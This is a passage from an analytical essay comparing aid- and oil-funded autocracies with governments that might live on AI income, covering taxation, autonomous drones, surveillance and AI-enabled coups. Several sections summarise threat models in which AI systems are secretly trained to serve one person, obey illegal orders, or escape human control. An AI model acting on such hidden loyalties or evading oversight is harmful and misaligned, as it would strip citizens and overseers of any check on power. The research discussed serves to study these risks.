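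Afghans got far more from their government's patrons than Zaireans had. SIGAR reports that deaths before age five fell by more than half between 2000 and 2019, and life expectancy rose from 56 to 65. Donors wanted these improvements and paid charities directly to run many of the clinics. They also pressed the government to collect taxes, and its own revenue rose from about 3 percent of GDP in the early years to 14 percent by 2019. Dependence on aid therefore does not always stop a government from taxing. But much of that revenue came from customs duties, and the government could not have paid its soldiers without foreign money.

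The patrons had less control over Afghan politicians than their share of the budget suggests. In 2010 the country's largest private bank, Kabul Bank, nearly collapsed after insiders, including relatives of the president and vice president, took more than $900 million in loans. Donors withheld some aid and demanded prosecutions, but progress was slow. The United States could not easily stop paying an army that was fighting beside its own soldiers. This dependence on the Afghan government made American threats less credible, as the Cold War had in Zaire.

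In February 2020 the United States made an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. American aircraft released 7,423 bombs and other munitions in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020. The contractors who maintained the Afghan air force also left in 2021. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on August 6, 2021, and entered Kabul nine days later, as President Ashraf Ghani fled.

SIGAR concluded that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important cause of the army's collapse, because it destroyed the soldiers' morale. SIGAR also blamed corruption and Ghani's habit of replacing commanders with loyalists. The United States was still paying most of the army's costs that summer, so a loss of funding alone cannot explain the collapse. The soldiers also needed air support, spare parts and a government they thought would survive.

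### Avoiding compromise at home

In *From Resilience to Revolution* (2016), the political scientist Sean Yom compares Iran, Kuwait and Jordan to explain why foreign protection can leave a ruler vulnerable. A ruler who faces serious opposition usually has to win over some of his opponents, perhaps by giving merchants contracts or tribes a share of government jobs. If a foreign power gives him the means to crush the opposition, he can avoid these concessions, but he then has fewer supporters when the next crisis comes.

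In Iran, American and British agents helped overthrow the elected prime minister in 1953 and strengthen the shah. American aid and training then helped the shah build an army and a secret police. Yom argues that the shah had little need to bargain with the clergy, merchants or workers, and that few Iranians defended him in 1979. Britain protected Kuwait against outside enemies, but Kuwait's ruler did not have that kind of help against his own citizens when merchants revolted in 1938. His family learned to buy the loyalty of many groups, and it still rules. Jordan falls in between. Its kings used foreign subsidies to provide army and government jobs for tribes east of the Jordan River, but largely excluded citizens of Palestinian origin.

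Oil complicates the comparison, because by the 1970s the shah had far more oil money than American aid, and Kuwait had much more oil per citizen than Iran. Jordan's monarchy has survived for decades on outside support, so narrow coalitions do not always collapse. Yom's theory fits Afghanistan quite well, though the republic's leaders shared posts among powerful regional commanders.

A patron can instead push a ruler to do more for his people. British advisers may have done so in Oman, but Taiwan is a better-documented case. After losing mainland China to the communists in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's government survived on Taiwan with American protection and about $100 million a year in economic aid. American and Chinese officials together ran a rural commission that supported land reform, farm improvements and public health work. In 1949 the government limited farm rents to 37.5 percent of the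 main crop, and from 1953 it sold land to tenants. The share of farm families who owned no land fell from about 39 percent in 1949 to 17 percent in 1957.

Chiang also had his own reasons for reform. He had just lost a war to a movement supported by poor peasants, and the Taiwanese landlords who lost land had little influence in his party. Wolf Ladejinsky, an American expert who had advised on the reforms in Taiwan, later had much less success in South Vietnam, where President Ngo Dinh Diem relied on landlords for support. American money seems to have helped most where the ruler already needed to keep poor farmers quiet. American interest in the welfare of the Taiwanese did not extend to their political freedom, and they remained under martial law until 1987.

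### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. By March his administration had canceled 83 percent of the programs run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. Britain, France and Germany were also cutting aid. The OECD predicted in mid-2025 that total aid would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year.

The clearest early effects of the cuts were on patients. More than 420 health facilities closed in Afghanistan in 2025, by the World Health Organization's count, and about three million people lost access to care. Most of this aid had bypassed the Taliban government, so the cuts closed clinics but took little from the government's budget. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected about 14 million additional deaths worldwide by 2030, including 4.5 million children under five. The estimates ranged from 8 to 20 million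 deaths and assumed that nobody would replace the lost programs.

Some governments replaced part of the lost aid. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the 2025 health budget. Ethiopia's parliament approved a levy on wages for a disaster fund, reportedly in part to make up for the loss of American aid. Paying the levy might eventually give Ethiopians some influence, but it could also be one more burden on people who cannot vote out the government.

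The United States has since offered some health aid on new terms, which send more money through governments and less through charities. In December 2025 it agreed to provide Kenya with up to $1.6 billion over five years, while Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Sending aid through governments could strengthen public clinics, but it could also give less honest governments more aid to misuse.

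It is too early to tell whether the cuts will make autocrats more responsive or more likely to fall. In Bermeo's data, substantial moves toward democracy occurred in about one of every 23 country-years, so researchers will need several more years to detect a change in how often they occur.

### From one dependence to another

A ruler who lives on foreign support depends on his patron instead of his citizens. He can ignore taxpayers, and sometimes his own army, only as long as the patron thinks he is worth supporting. His citizens may benefit if the patron wants clinics or elections, but they can't vote in the patron's country and have no part in its negotiations with him.

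The ruler can bargain too. In 2009 Kyrgyzstan's president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, threatened to close an American air base that supplied the war in Afghanistan, and the United States agreed to raise the rent from $17.4 million to $60 million a year. He still lost power in April 2010, after protests over corruption and higher utility prices, and the Americans kept the base for another four years.

Losing a patron doesn't necessarily make citizens matter more to a ruler. The Taliban government has no patron on the scale of the republic's. According to the World Bank, it collected about $2.2 billion in domestic revenue in the year to March 2023, nearly as much as the republic had raised. It needs its people's taxes far more than Ghani did, yet it bars girls from secondary school and women from most jobs.

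## Whether AI income would work like oil income

Oil companies, donors and allied governments have all paid rulers who took little from their own people. Labor-replacing AI might one day do the same, and several writers argue that governments funded by it would neglect people as some oil states do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI and robots replace most paid labor.
2. The income they earn goes to a small number of owners.
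3. Governments come to live on that income instead of taxing people's work.
4. Governments that live on such income neglect their people.
5. Therefore AI-funded governments would neglect theirs.

Oil states offer no evidence on whether AI will replace most labor. Even if it does, governments may find AI income much harder to collect than oil income, and not every government with oil income has neglected its people.

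### Three versions of the argument

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the comparison with oil most directly, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that companies and states look after ordinary people because people bring in money or could threaten their power, and that once machines bring in the money, a state gains nothing by paying for schools. They expect governments to rely mainly on corporate taxes, which made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. They would see it as a sign of the curse if budgets became more like those of Norway, where they put oil at about 30 percent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where they put it at about 75 percent.

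*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people in order to function. This argument does not depend on anyone being selfish. One of its examples is the rentier state, which can pay less attention to its citizens because it needs less tax from them. Drago and Laine mostly worry about a few people controlling AI, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect power to pass to AI systems whose work is too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. People might then live comfortably under an efficient government but have no influence over it. An oil monarchy with good hospitals is therefore a counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument but not to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

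In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a worst case, which he considers unlikely, where the owners of robots stop needing other people. He compares it with colonialism and feudalism. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, but the owner of enough robots might need nobody. Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory and pays corporate, payroll, income and consumption taxes. If the family switches the factory to making robots that grow its food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages left to tax. The government could then end up poor, unlike the government of an oil state.

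### Whether AI income is a rent

Oil that is cheap to extract earns a large rent because few places have it. A data center has no such natural advantage, and its chips become obsolete within a few years.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and lasts five years, and customers pay $3.5 billion a year to use the AI it runs. Each year the owner spends $0.7 billion on electricity and staff, sets aside $2 billion toward replacing the center, and expects $0.8 billion as an ordinary 8 percent return. Nothing is left over, so there is no rent. If the owner's AI is so much better than its rivals' that customers pay $6 billion a year, then $2.5 billion of that is rent, but only until a rival catches up.

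The difference affects how much a government can take. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a tax on rent does not discourage investment, because the owner would have invested for less, but a tax on the ordinary return does. A Gulf ruler could take nearly all the rent from cheap oil and still find companies willing to pump it. A government that took half of the $0.8 billion in the example might find that nobody replaced the chips. Drago and Laine point out that AI cannot run out as oil can, but AI income can disappear if investors leave. An AI-funded ruler might therefore have to treat investors well, though this would give him no reason to treat anyone else well.

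Some AI companies may still earn large rents. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models an economy in which competition drives down the return on robots while the owner of the best AI keeps charging a licence fee. He sets this fee at about an eighth of the economy's output and suggests it could reach a quarter, or approach half, if a few companies dominate. But he assumes these figures rather than estimating them from AI companies' earnings.

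Carvalho thought weaker market power had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. Even then, he notes, the profits might go to companies that build services using cheap AI. Cisco supplied much of the equipment for the early internet, but Google and Amazon made more money from the internet. AI could generate a huge income without much of it being rent, and it is hard to predict which companies would get the rent.

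### Who could tax it, and where

An oil company cannot move an oil field to a country with lower taxes, but an AI company can serve customers from abroad and choose where to register its intellectual property. Suppose an AI company's local subsidiary sells $1 billion of AI services and spends $80 million on staff and marketing. If it also pays $900 million to an affiliate in a tax haven for the right to use the AI, it declares only $20 million of profit. A 25 percent tax on that profit would raise $5 million, while a 5 percent levy on sales would raise $50 million.

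This is roughly what happens in Wossnig's model, where taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing largely fail to capture the licence fee, but a levy on sales in the country, or on the fee as it leaves, does capture it. The results also depend on where the owners live. The United States has many of the leading AI companies, so its main problem would be sharing the gains among Americans. Britain would mostly pay the fee, and foreigners would gradually come to own about 70 percent of its capital.

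*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists many other taxes that economists have proposed, including taxes on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI is hard to define for tax purposes because companies build it into so many other products, and that companies may move to avoid a tax.

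Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, charged as a percentage of the customer's bill in the country where the customer uses the AI. This would let countries without AI companies collect some revenue. But the proposal would exempt business customers to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaces its accountants with AI would not pay the tax. The government would have to tax that use indirectly, through whatever the company sells to consumers.

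So labor-replacing AI might turn a few governments into rentiers and leave many others short of money. Even a government that hosts AI companies might have less control over its income than an oil monarchy. Carvalho expects the US government to strike a deal with its AI companies in which they pay more tax and gain a say in how the government spends the money. Such a government would be more like a ruler who depends on a patron than one who controls an oil field.

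### Taxes when labor earns little

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labor, as a share of the economy's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of output when capital gets 40 percent of income, and just under 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent. But if the economy had grown tenfold in the meantime, the smaller share would be worth about twice as much as the larger one.

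Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation from labor to consumption. Replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. A government that taxes consumption depends on consumers for revenue only if they have income of their own. Suppose a woman without work receives $10,000 from the government and spends all of it. At a rate of 37.5 percent, she pays $2,727 in tax and gets $7,273 worth of goods. She and the government would be in the same position if it gave her $7,273 and didn't tax her purchases. In an economy without paid work, the government's net revenue would therefore come from people who own capital.

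If AI systems eventually used most resources themselves, for example to build more data centers, a tax on human consumption would raise little. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest model.

Less drastic automation could cause budget trouble much sooner. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labor income at about 37 percent but capital income at only about 20 percent. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, initially cutting the cost of each of those tasks by a fifth. The economy grows by 12 percent, but if public services grow with demand, budget deficits rise by 0.87 percentage points of value added (roughly, national output), mostly because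 income has moved from labor to capital. If governments keep services at their old level, deficits fall by 1.54 points.

Ownership makes a large difference here too. If foreigners supply all the extra capital and pay tax on it only in their home countries, deficits rise by 2.9 points whether or not services grow. If they pay tax where the capital operates, deficits rise by 0.8 points when services grow and 0.2 points when they do not.

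These scenarios are not forecasts. Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone still has a job, tax rates stay the same, firms can rent unlimited capital at a fixed price, and cash benefits grow with the economy. Their main model also has no AI rents. It is therefore weak evidence about an economy without human workers, but it does show that automation can strain a government's finances long before it makes taxpayers unnecessary.

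No government appears to publish how much revenue it gets from AI, and the amount is probably still small. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, recorded about $11 billion of income tax for the year to January 2025. Even if all of it had gone to the US government, it would have been about 0.2 percent of federal revenue. Nvidia's profits have grown rapidly since, but five times as much tax would still have been only about 1 percent. These percentages leave out other AI companies and the tax shareholders pay on their gains, but they are far below the share of government revenue that oil provides in Kuwait or Iraq.

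### What the AI papers say about oil states

Some oil-funded governments neglect their people. Irwin and colleagues go much further and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, as their low child death rates suggest. Many foreign workers in both countries are poor, but they are not citizens. The statement is closer to the truth for Venezuela after its economy collapsed in the 2010s. The error undermines the evidence that governments would lose interest in people who no longer fund them, but it does not affect the case for token taxes as a source of revenue.

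Kulveit and colleagues are more careful, but they state as fact that people participate less in politics when they pay no tax. The evidence for this is mixed, and oil royalties raised turnout in some Brazilian towns.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Drago and Laine's first example of the resource curse, is a weak example of a government that can do without taxpayers. They use it because most of its people are poor although it has $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But unmined minerals provide no income, and by their own figures the government gets only about a third of its revenue from mining.

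Their treatment of oil states is better. They cite the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea and accept Eibl and Hertog's argument that a threat of revolt can make a ruler generous. They also quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that, without such a threat, oil-rich rulers will enrich themselves and provide little welfare. That expectation is theoretical, and Eibl and Hertog did not test it against countries without oil.

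Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on the threat of revolt. The first is that it leaves the ruler's incentives unchanged, because he would still prefer to spend the money on something else. This is correct, but people still benefit from the services he funds, as when a clinic saves a child's life. The second is that a ruler who has made concessions can go back to repression. Oman's services have outlasted its rebellion by decades, but Omanis have remained able to cause trouble, so Oman doesn't show whether services would last if citizens lost that ability.

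Their last and strongest reason is that they expect AI to let governments detect nearly every serious threat and perhaps defeat any uprising with autonomous drones. If they are right, people under an AI-funded ruler could not apply the pressure that helped Omanis, and Oman's success would be a poor guide to their prospects.

Evidence from oil states may also understate the danger, because labor-replacing AI, unlike oil alone, would reduce what a ruler gains from people's work.

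### Whether votes would be enough

The argument is hardest to assess for rich democracies, where people can vote out a government that neglects them. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points to Norway's oil fund as a case of a capable state turning concentrated rents into assets for everyone, though it acknowledges that oil rents and AI rents differ. Drago and Laine also regard Norway as a success but doubt that many countries could copy it. They cite work by Masi and Ricciuti which suggests that oil does more harm where democracy is already weak. This doubt about copying Norway applies less to a country such as Denmark, which already has honest officials and a long record of fair elections.

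Carvalho, like Kulveit and colleagues, worries that democracy itself may depend on people being needed. Carvalho draws on research by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up some power and wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. Strikes and riots were dangerous partly because they stopped production. If machines did the work, people could still vote, but they would have less power to resist a government that ignored the result. Kulveit and colleagues also think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret the laws.

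Norway cannot settle the question because its government still depends on taxpayers. Alaska is a somewhat better test. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, and for decades oil provided most of the money its legislators could freely spend. It remained a democracy and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, when oil revenue was low, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But Alaskans live under federal courts and pay federal taxes, and Alaska still needs people to work.

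Pensioners offer some evidence that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs. Retired Europeans do little paid work and seldom riot, yet their governments pay them large pensions, probably in large part because they vote. But they also have children who work, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. If hardly anyone worked, voters would lose these allies.

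No democracy has yet governed people whose taxes and labor it did not need, so both sides are extrapolating. One response is to act while people still have leverage. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies, which would give people an income that did not depend on their work. A later government could try to take that ownership away, as Kuwait has taken citizenship from people with a share in its oil wealth. Independent courts would make that harder, if they stayed independent.

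### Gulf oil money in AI

Gulf rulers are already using oil income to buy into AI. In 2024 Abu Dhabi set up an investment company, MGX, which bought a stake in OpenAI. In January 2025 MGX became one of the first four funders of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers in the United States. That May, the Emirates and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, to be built by the Emirati company G42. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

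Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in the same month. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025. In February 2026 MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, and Humain announced a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI.

Through these investments, Gulf governments use oil income to buy a share of any future AI profits. If AI companies become hugely profitable, these governments could receive a large income without taxing anyone, even if the companies stay in California. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, so stakes in them have produced gains on paper rather than money for salaries and hospitals. Oil and gas still pay for most of what these governments provide.

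The investments also create a new dependence on the United States. Gulf rulers own the oil under their land, but they need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It could refuse the next request, and the chips already in place will become obsolete.

The Gulf provides no evidence yet about how a government funded by AI would treat its people. It may eventually, but automation would probably affect foreigners first, since they do most of the work that AI and robots could replace. Gulf governments could cancel their visas and send them home. Citizens would have less to lose because their benefits have never depended much on their labor.

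## What oil-funded rulers still need and AI-equipped rulers might not

A ruler with oil can do without most taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers, officials, foreign customers and little unrest at home. AI might reduce these needs as well. If one of these needs led an oil-funded ruler to treat people decently, the historical record underestimates how badly a ruler without that need would treat them. It overestimates this if the need made the oil-funded ruler treat people worse, for instance because he feared his own army.

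### Soldiers and police who can refuse

The shah of Iran used oil money to build one of the strongest armies in the Middle East, but he could not make his soldiers keep firing on crowds. Conscripts deserted during the protests of 1978 and 1979. On February 11, 1979, the generals declared the army neutral, and the monarchy's last government fell the same day.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse. Once AI can do their work, a leader can replace them with systems that won't refuse.

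Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could openly order military and government systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, and the army could adopt them without noticing. Or a few people could gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They are mainly concerned with coups, including in democracies, but the argument also applies to rulers already in office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes such a ruler, a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots to put down uprisings.

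The argument assumes that the machines will follow illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which could make a machine army harder to misuse than a human one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can permit the disobedience that human soldiers are capable of. A parliament could require this capacity to disobey before buying such weapons, but an autocrat buying his own would have strong reasons not to.

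If AI does replace soldiers, a ruler could go further in using force on his people than oil-funded rulers have. His motives may be slightly better than theirs, because a ruler with no officers to fear would not need to spend billions on an inland capital, as Obiang did.

### Drones and surveillance in 2026

On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones with no radio link to an operator flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Software on one drone chose a target, probably propane tanks. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In two of the drones, investigators found a consumer minicomputer that costs as little as $249.

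One analyst said a strike on a petrol station caused the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) considers the strike a more limited case, because people had chosen the station as the target area. It considers Russia's V2U drone more advanced, since some versions seem to pick their targets without an operator.

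Most drones still need a human operator, who usually picks the target before software takes over for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Nobody has reliable counts, but Salon reports that drones with AI guidance are a small percentage of the millions used by both sides in the war in Ukraine. Their number is rising fast, and Ukraine's defense ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January. A specialist quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expects operators to remain necessary for years. A drone that flies 200 kilometers alone can go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

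A ruler may not need to eliminate operators if he needs very few. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified this. At that ratio, 100 operators could control 20,000 drones. A ruler could choose all 100 from his relatives. He would still need mechanics and suppliers, however, and so few operators could easily conspire against him.

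Police work is harder to automate than an attack on a fuel tank, because police have to tell an organizer from a bystander, search houses and guard prisoners. But a ruler willing to kill indiscriminately needs much less accuracy. Autonomous weapons might therefore replace soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd long before they replace detectives.

International law is unlikely to prevent this soon. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing rules on autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They met under a convention that covers armed conflict and, since a 2001 amendment, expressly excludes riots.

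Surveillance technology already does some of the work of police and informers. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to find women who were not wearing headscarves. It also described an app that let police and approved volunteers report a car's license plate, which triggered a text warning to the owner. People still had to file the reports and impound the cars. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that these systems do not have to be advanced or even accurate to help a government control people. Much of the danger comes from combining databases and from officials trusting the output too readily.

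### Officials and engineers

Officials can resist orders by delaying, leaking or resigning, and skilled ones are hard to replace. Qaddafi dismantled much of Libya's bureaucracy, but his colleagues would not let amateurs run the oil industry. If AI could manage an oil terminal and a national payroll, a ruler would no longer have to keep on good terms with the people who do those jobs now.

Iraq's government spent about three-quarters of its income on public employees in the first five months of 2026. A ruler who did not need their work could in principle save most of that money, so the record of oil-funded rulers makes the prospects of people who live on state salaries look better than they would be under AI-equipped rulers. The record is less misleading about the Gulf, where many government jobs exist mainly to keep citizens quiet and could survive AI as long as citizens can still cause trouble.

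The record of these autocracies may overstate how badly people who depend on public services would fare under AI-equipped rulers. Some people went without services because the state was incompetent or corrupt, even when its leaders had approved the money. AI could route money directly to clinics and help a few nurses treat many patients. It could also give rulers more accurate information. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the government took grain based on those reports. But better administration only helps if the ruler wants people to have the services, and Niyazov knowingly replaced midwives with conscripts.

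### Foreign customers, patrons and suppliers

Oil buyers seldom ask how the seller treats his people, but dealing with foreigners has still exposed rulers to some outside pressure. French courts could convict Teodorín because he spent money in France, and Qatar changed its labor laws under scrutiny as a World Cup host. A ruler whose machines made everything he wanted at home could ignore foreign courts and unions, so the record of oil-funded rulers would be too hopeful a guide to how he would treat his people.

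No ruler is close to that position. Even the United States and China cannot make the most advanced chips without foreign equipment, and Gulf governments need American permission to buy them. For now, a ruler who wants the best AI probably depends on foreigners more than an oil exporter does. This dependence would help his citizens only if the suppliers asked for something on the citizens' behalf.

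AI weapons could also let a weak ruler stay in power without a patron's troops. This would change little for people under a ruler like Mobutu, whose patrons asked him to do almost nothing for his citizens. Afghans would have lost more, because their government's patrons paid for clinics. The Afghan record therefore overstates how well people would fare under a ruler with nobody to please abroad.

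An AI company might gain some of a patron's power. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic refused two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times. In February SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite internet terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, but the Russians responded by relying more on drones that relay one another's signals. Nvidia's minicomputers turn up in Russian weapons even though the company says it does not sell them in Russia.

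These cases suggest a supplier can hinder a government but rarely stop one that has alternatives. A ruler can also download some AI models and run them on his own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off. He would depend on his supplier much more if only one company had AI good enough to run an army.

AI systems could themselves be a problem for a ruler who depends on them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because a state cannot threaten or punish a machine, and "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in any human sense. Machines do lack human loyalty, but a ruler doesn't need it if they reliably do what he tells them. Whether anyone can build such machines is an unsolved technical problem. Until someone solves it, a careful ruler would keep human soldiers as a check on the machines, much as Qaddafi kept young militants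 as a check on his army.

An AI-equipped ruler would also need engineers to train and update his systems, and they could secretly make the systems loyal to someone else. Like palace guards, they would be few, well paid and dangerous to him. He would depend on only a small group of people and have no reason to look after anyone outside it. If the systems escaped everyone's control, he would lose power, but his people would not necessarily gain any.

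### Income and rulers that do not last

Oil runs out, and its price can halve within a year. This gives rulers a reason to prepare their citizens for other work, which may be partly why Qatar tried to improve its schools. A ruler who expected AI income to continue forever would have no such reason, so the record of oil states is a little too hopeful as a guide to how that ruler would treat citizens. The effect is probably small, since Equatorial Guinea's social spending has fallen along with its oil output. AI income could be less durable than oil income if competitors drive down profits.

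Lasting income could even help people who can still threaten the ruler, because in the spending formula he spends more to keep them quiet when he has more to lose. That makes the record slightly too gloomy for them, but not for anyone else.

Rulers also die or lose power, and several countries have benefited when one did. Turkmenistan restored its pensions after Niyazov's death, and Equatorial Guinea's schools reopened after Macías lost power. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, lists foreign enemies, internal resistance and succession problems as the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes, and argues that AI could weaken all three. A dictator could tell an AI system to pursue his aims after his death and use digital error correction to keep those aims from changing.

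80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent totalitarian rule at below 1 percent over roughly the next century. It calls the calculation very simplified, and the result depends heavily on a guess that a dictator who tried would succeed only 5 percent of the time. But the difference in succession between oil-funded and AI-equipped rulers matters even if the regime is not permanent. Turkmen pensioners would have suffered if Niyazov had ruled for even ten more years. The record of oil-funded rulers is therefore too hopeful a guide to succession under AI.

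### Revolt and sabotage

Much of oil-funded rulers' generosity comes from fear of unrest, which is probably the largest source of bias in the record. If AI can defeat any uprising, as Drago and Laine fear, the record is a much too hopeful guide to AI-equipped rulers, because people like the Omanis and the Niger Delta's fighters would have nothing to bargain with.

People might still be able to sabotage AI. A hypothetical data center with sales of $6 billion a year would lose about $16 million for each day without power, which is more than a day's oil from one of the Delta's largest pipelines is worth at $80 a barrel. A data center is much easier to guard than hundreds of miles of creeks, and it can have its own generators, but its outside power lines and data cables are exposed. Rebels could also use AI. A Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for drones from $150 and says it makes them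 two to five times as likely to hit their targets. A ruler would be safe only if his AI stayed well ahead of whatever his opponents could buy.

Strikes would be harder to replace, since a worker whom nobody needs gains nothing by staying at home.

The record of oil-rich autocracies may also overstate how much violence AI-equipped rulers would use. The threats that led oil-rich rulers to expand schooling also led them to use more repression. A ruler with no opponents would have less reason to torture people. His subjects might suffer less violence than Omanis did during the rebellion, but they might also get fewer clinics than the rebellion brought to Oman.

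### Whether abundance makes generosity cheap

Even a ruler who needs nobody might look after people if it cost him almost nothing. As an illustration, suppose he gives 0.1 percent of his yearly income to 10 million people.

| Ruler's yearly income | Total gift | Gift per person |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $10,000 |

The larger income is a little less than the world economy produces today. This ruler would have to cut the share he gives away from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent to bring the gift back down to $10 a person, so even very weak concern could keep people out of poverty. But he has to care at least a little, because if he gives nothing, his larger income doesn't help them.

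Equatorial Guinea is discouraging evidence. It had oil wealth of about $8,000 a person, but its government spent $75 to $120 a person on health in 2011, depending on which population figure is right. Still, President Obiang's money was limited, and clinics competed for it with a new capital and his relatives' contracts. A ruler with a thousand times as much might have money left for clinics after buying everything he wanted more.

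The Gulf is a better test because some of its states are much richer. Their generosity to citizens fits the abundance argument, but citizens can also cause trouble for rulers. Kuwait's stateless Bidoon have much less power to do so. By outside estimates, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund holds about $1 trillion, and 0.1 percent of that would pay $10,000 to each of 100,000 people. The government has instead spent decades treating the Bidoon as illegal residents. Recognizing them would give them and their descendants a lasting claim on the state, and many Kuwaitis don't accept them as members.

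Abundance also does not protect people who have something the ruler wants. Machines could make food and medicine cheap, but running the machines would still require land for mines, power plants and data centers. People in the Niger Delta were harmed because they lived where the oil was, and a richer government might have drilled more.

### Whether security makes rulers kinder

In 2026, writers on AI safety debated how a ruler would behave once an obedient AI had secured his power. The optimists think most people care at least slightly about others, and they blame past cruelty mainly on fear of rivals, competition for scarce wealth and advisers who told rulers what they wanted to hear. They argue that these causes would not apply to a ruler who was safe, rich and well informed, and that he might become kinder over decades of reflection and criticism. One optimist still puts the chance of a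 truly horrible result at 1 to 10 percent, because a sadist might take power.

The skeptics deny that feeling safe will make a ruler care about his people. They argue that a comfortable person has little reason to question himself, and that a ruler who has always liked flatterers will choose an AI that flatters him. Even a ruler who means well might force his religion or his theory of society on everyone. They point to Leopold II, king of the Belgians, whose agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to obtain rubber. He ruled both countries, but only the Belgians had a parliament, and the Congolese had no say in how he ruled them. An optimist can answer that Leopold wanted the rubber money, which a ruler with limitless wealth would not need.

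Some evidence from oil and gas states supports the optimists. Repression tends to rise when rulers face threats, and fear of a coup helps to explain why Obiang built a new capital in the jungle while his people needed nurses.

Other evidence favors the skeptics. Qaboos built schools in Oman because he was in danger. Niyazov faced no organized opposition inside Turkmenistan and still canceled pensions. Migrant workers cannot overthrow Gulf rulers, yet they have not been treated kindly. Greed could explain that, since employers profit from cheap labor, but it is harder to see who profits from keeping the Bidoon stateless. The Kuwaiti government accused many Bidoon of helping Iraq's occupation, so fear may have been part of the reason.

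These cases cannot show how complete security would affect a ruler, because no oil-funded ruler has had it. Even Niyazov reported an attempt on his life in November 2002 and responded with mass arrests. Emirati rulers are among the safest, but they still have to worry about ambitious relatives, armed neighbors and an American protector. No ruler has had an adviser with nothing to gain from flattery, or centuries in which to change his mind. The record gives little support to the idea that somewhat safer rulers are generally kinder, but it cannot rule out that a ruler with nothing left to fear would change in character.

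### Two rulers who need nobody

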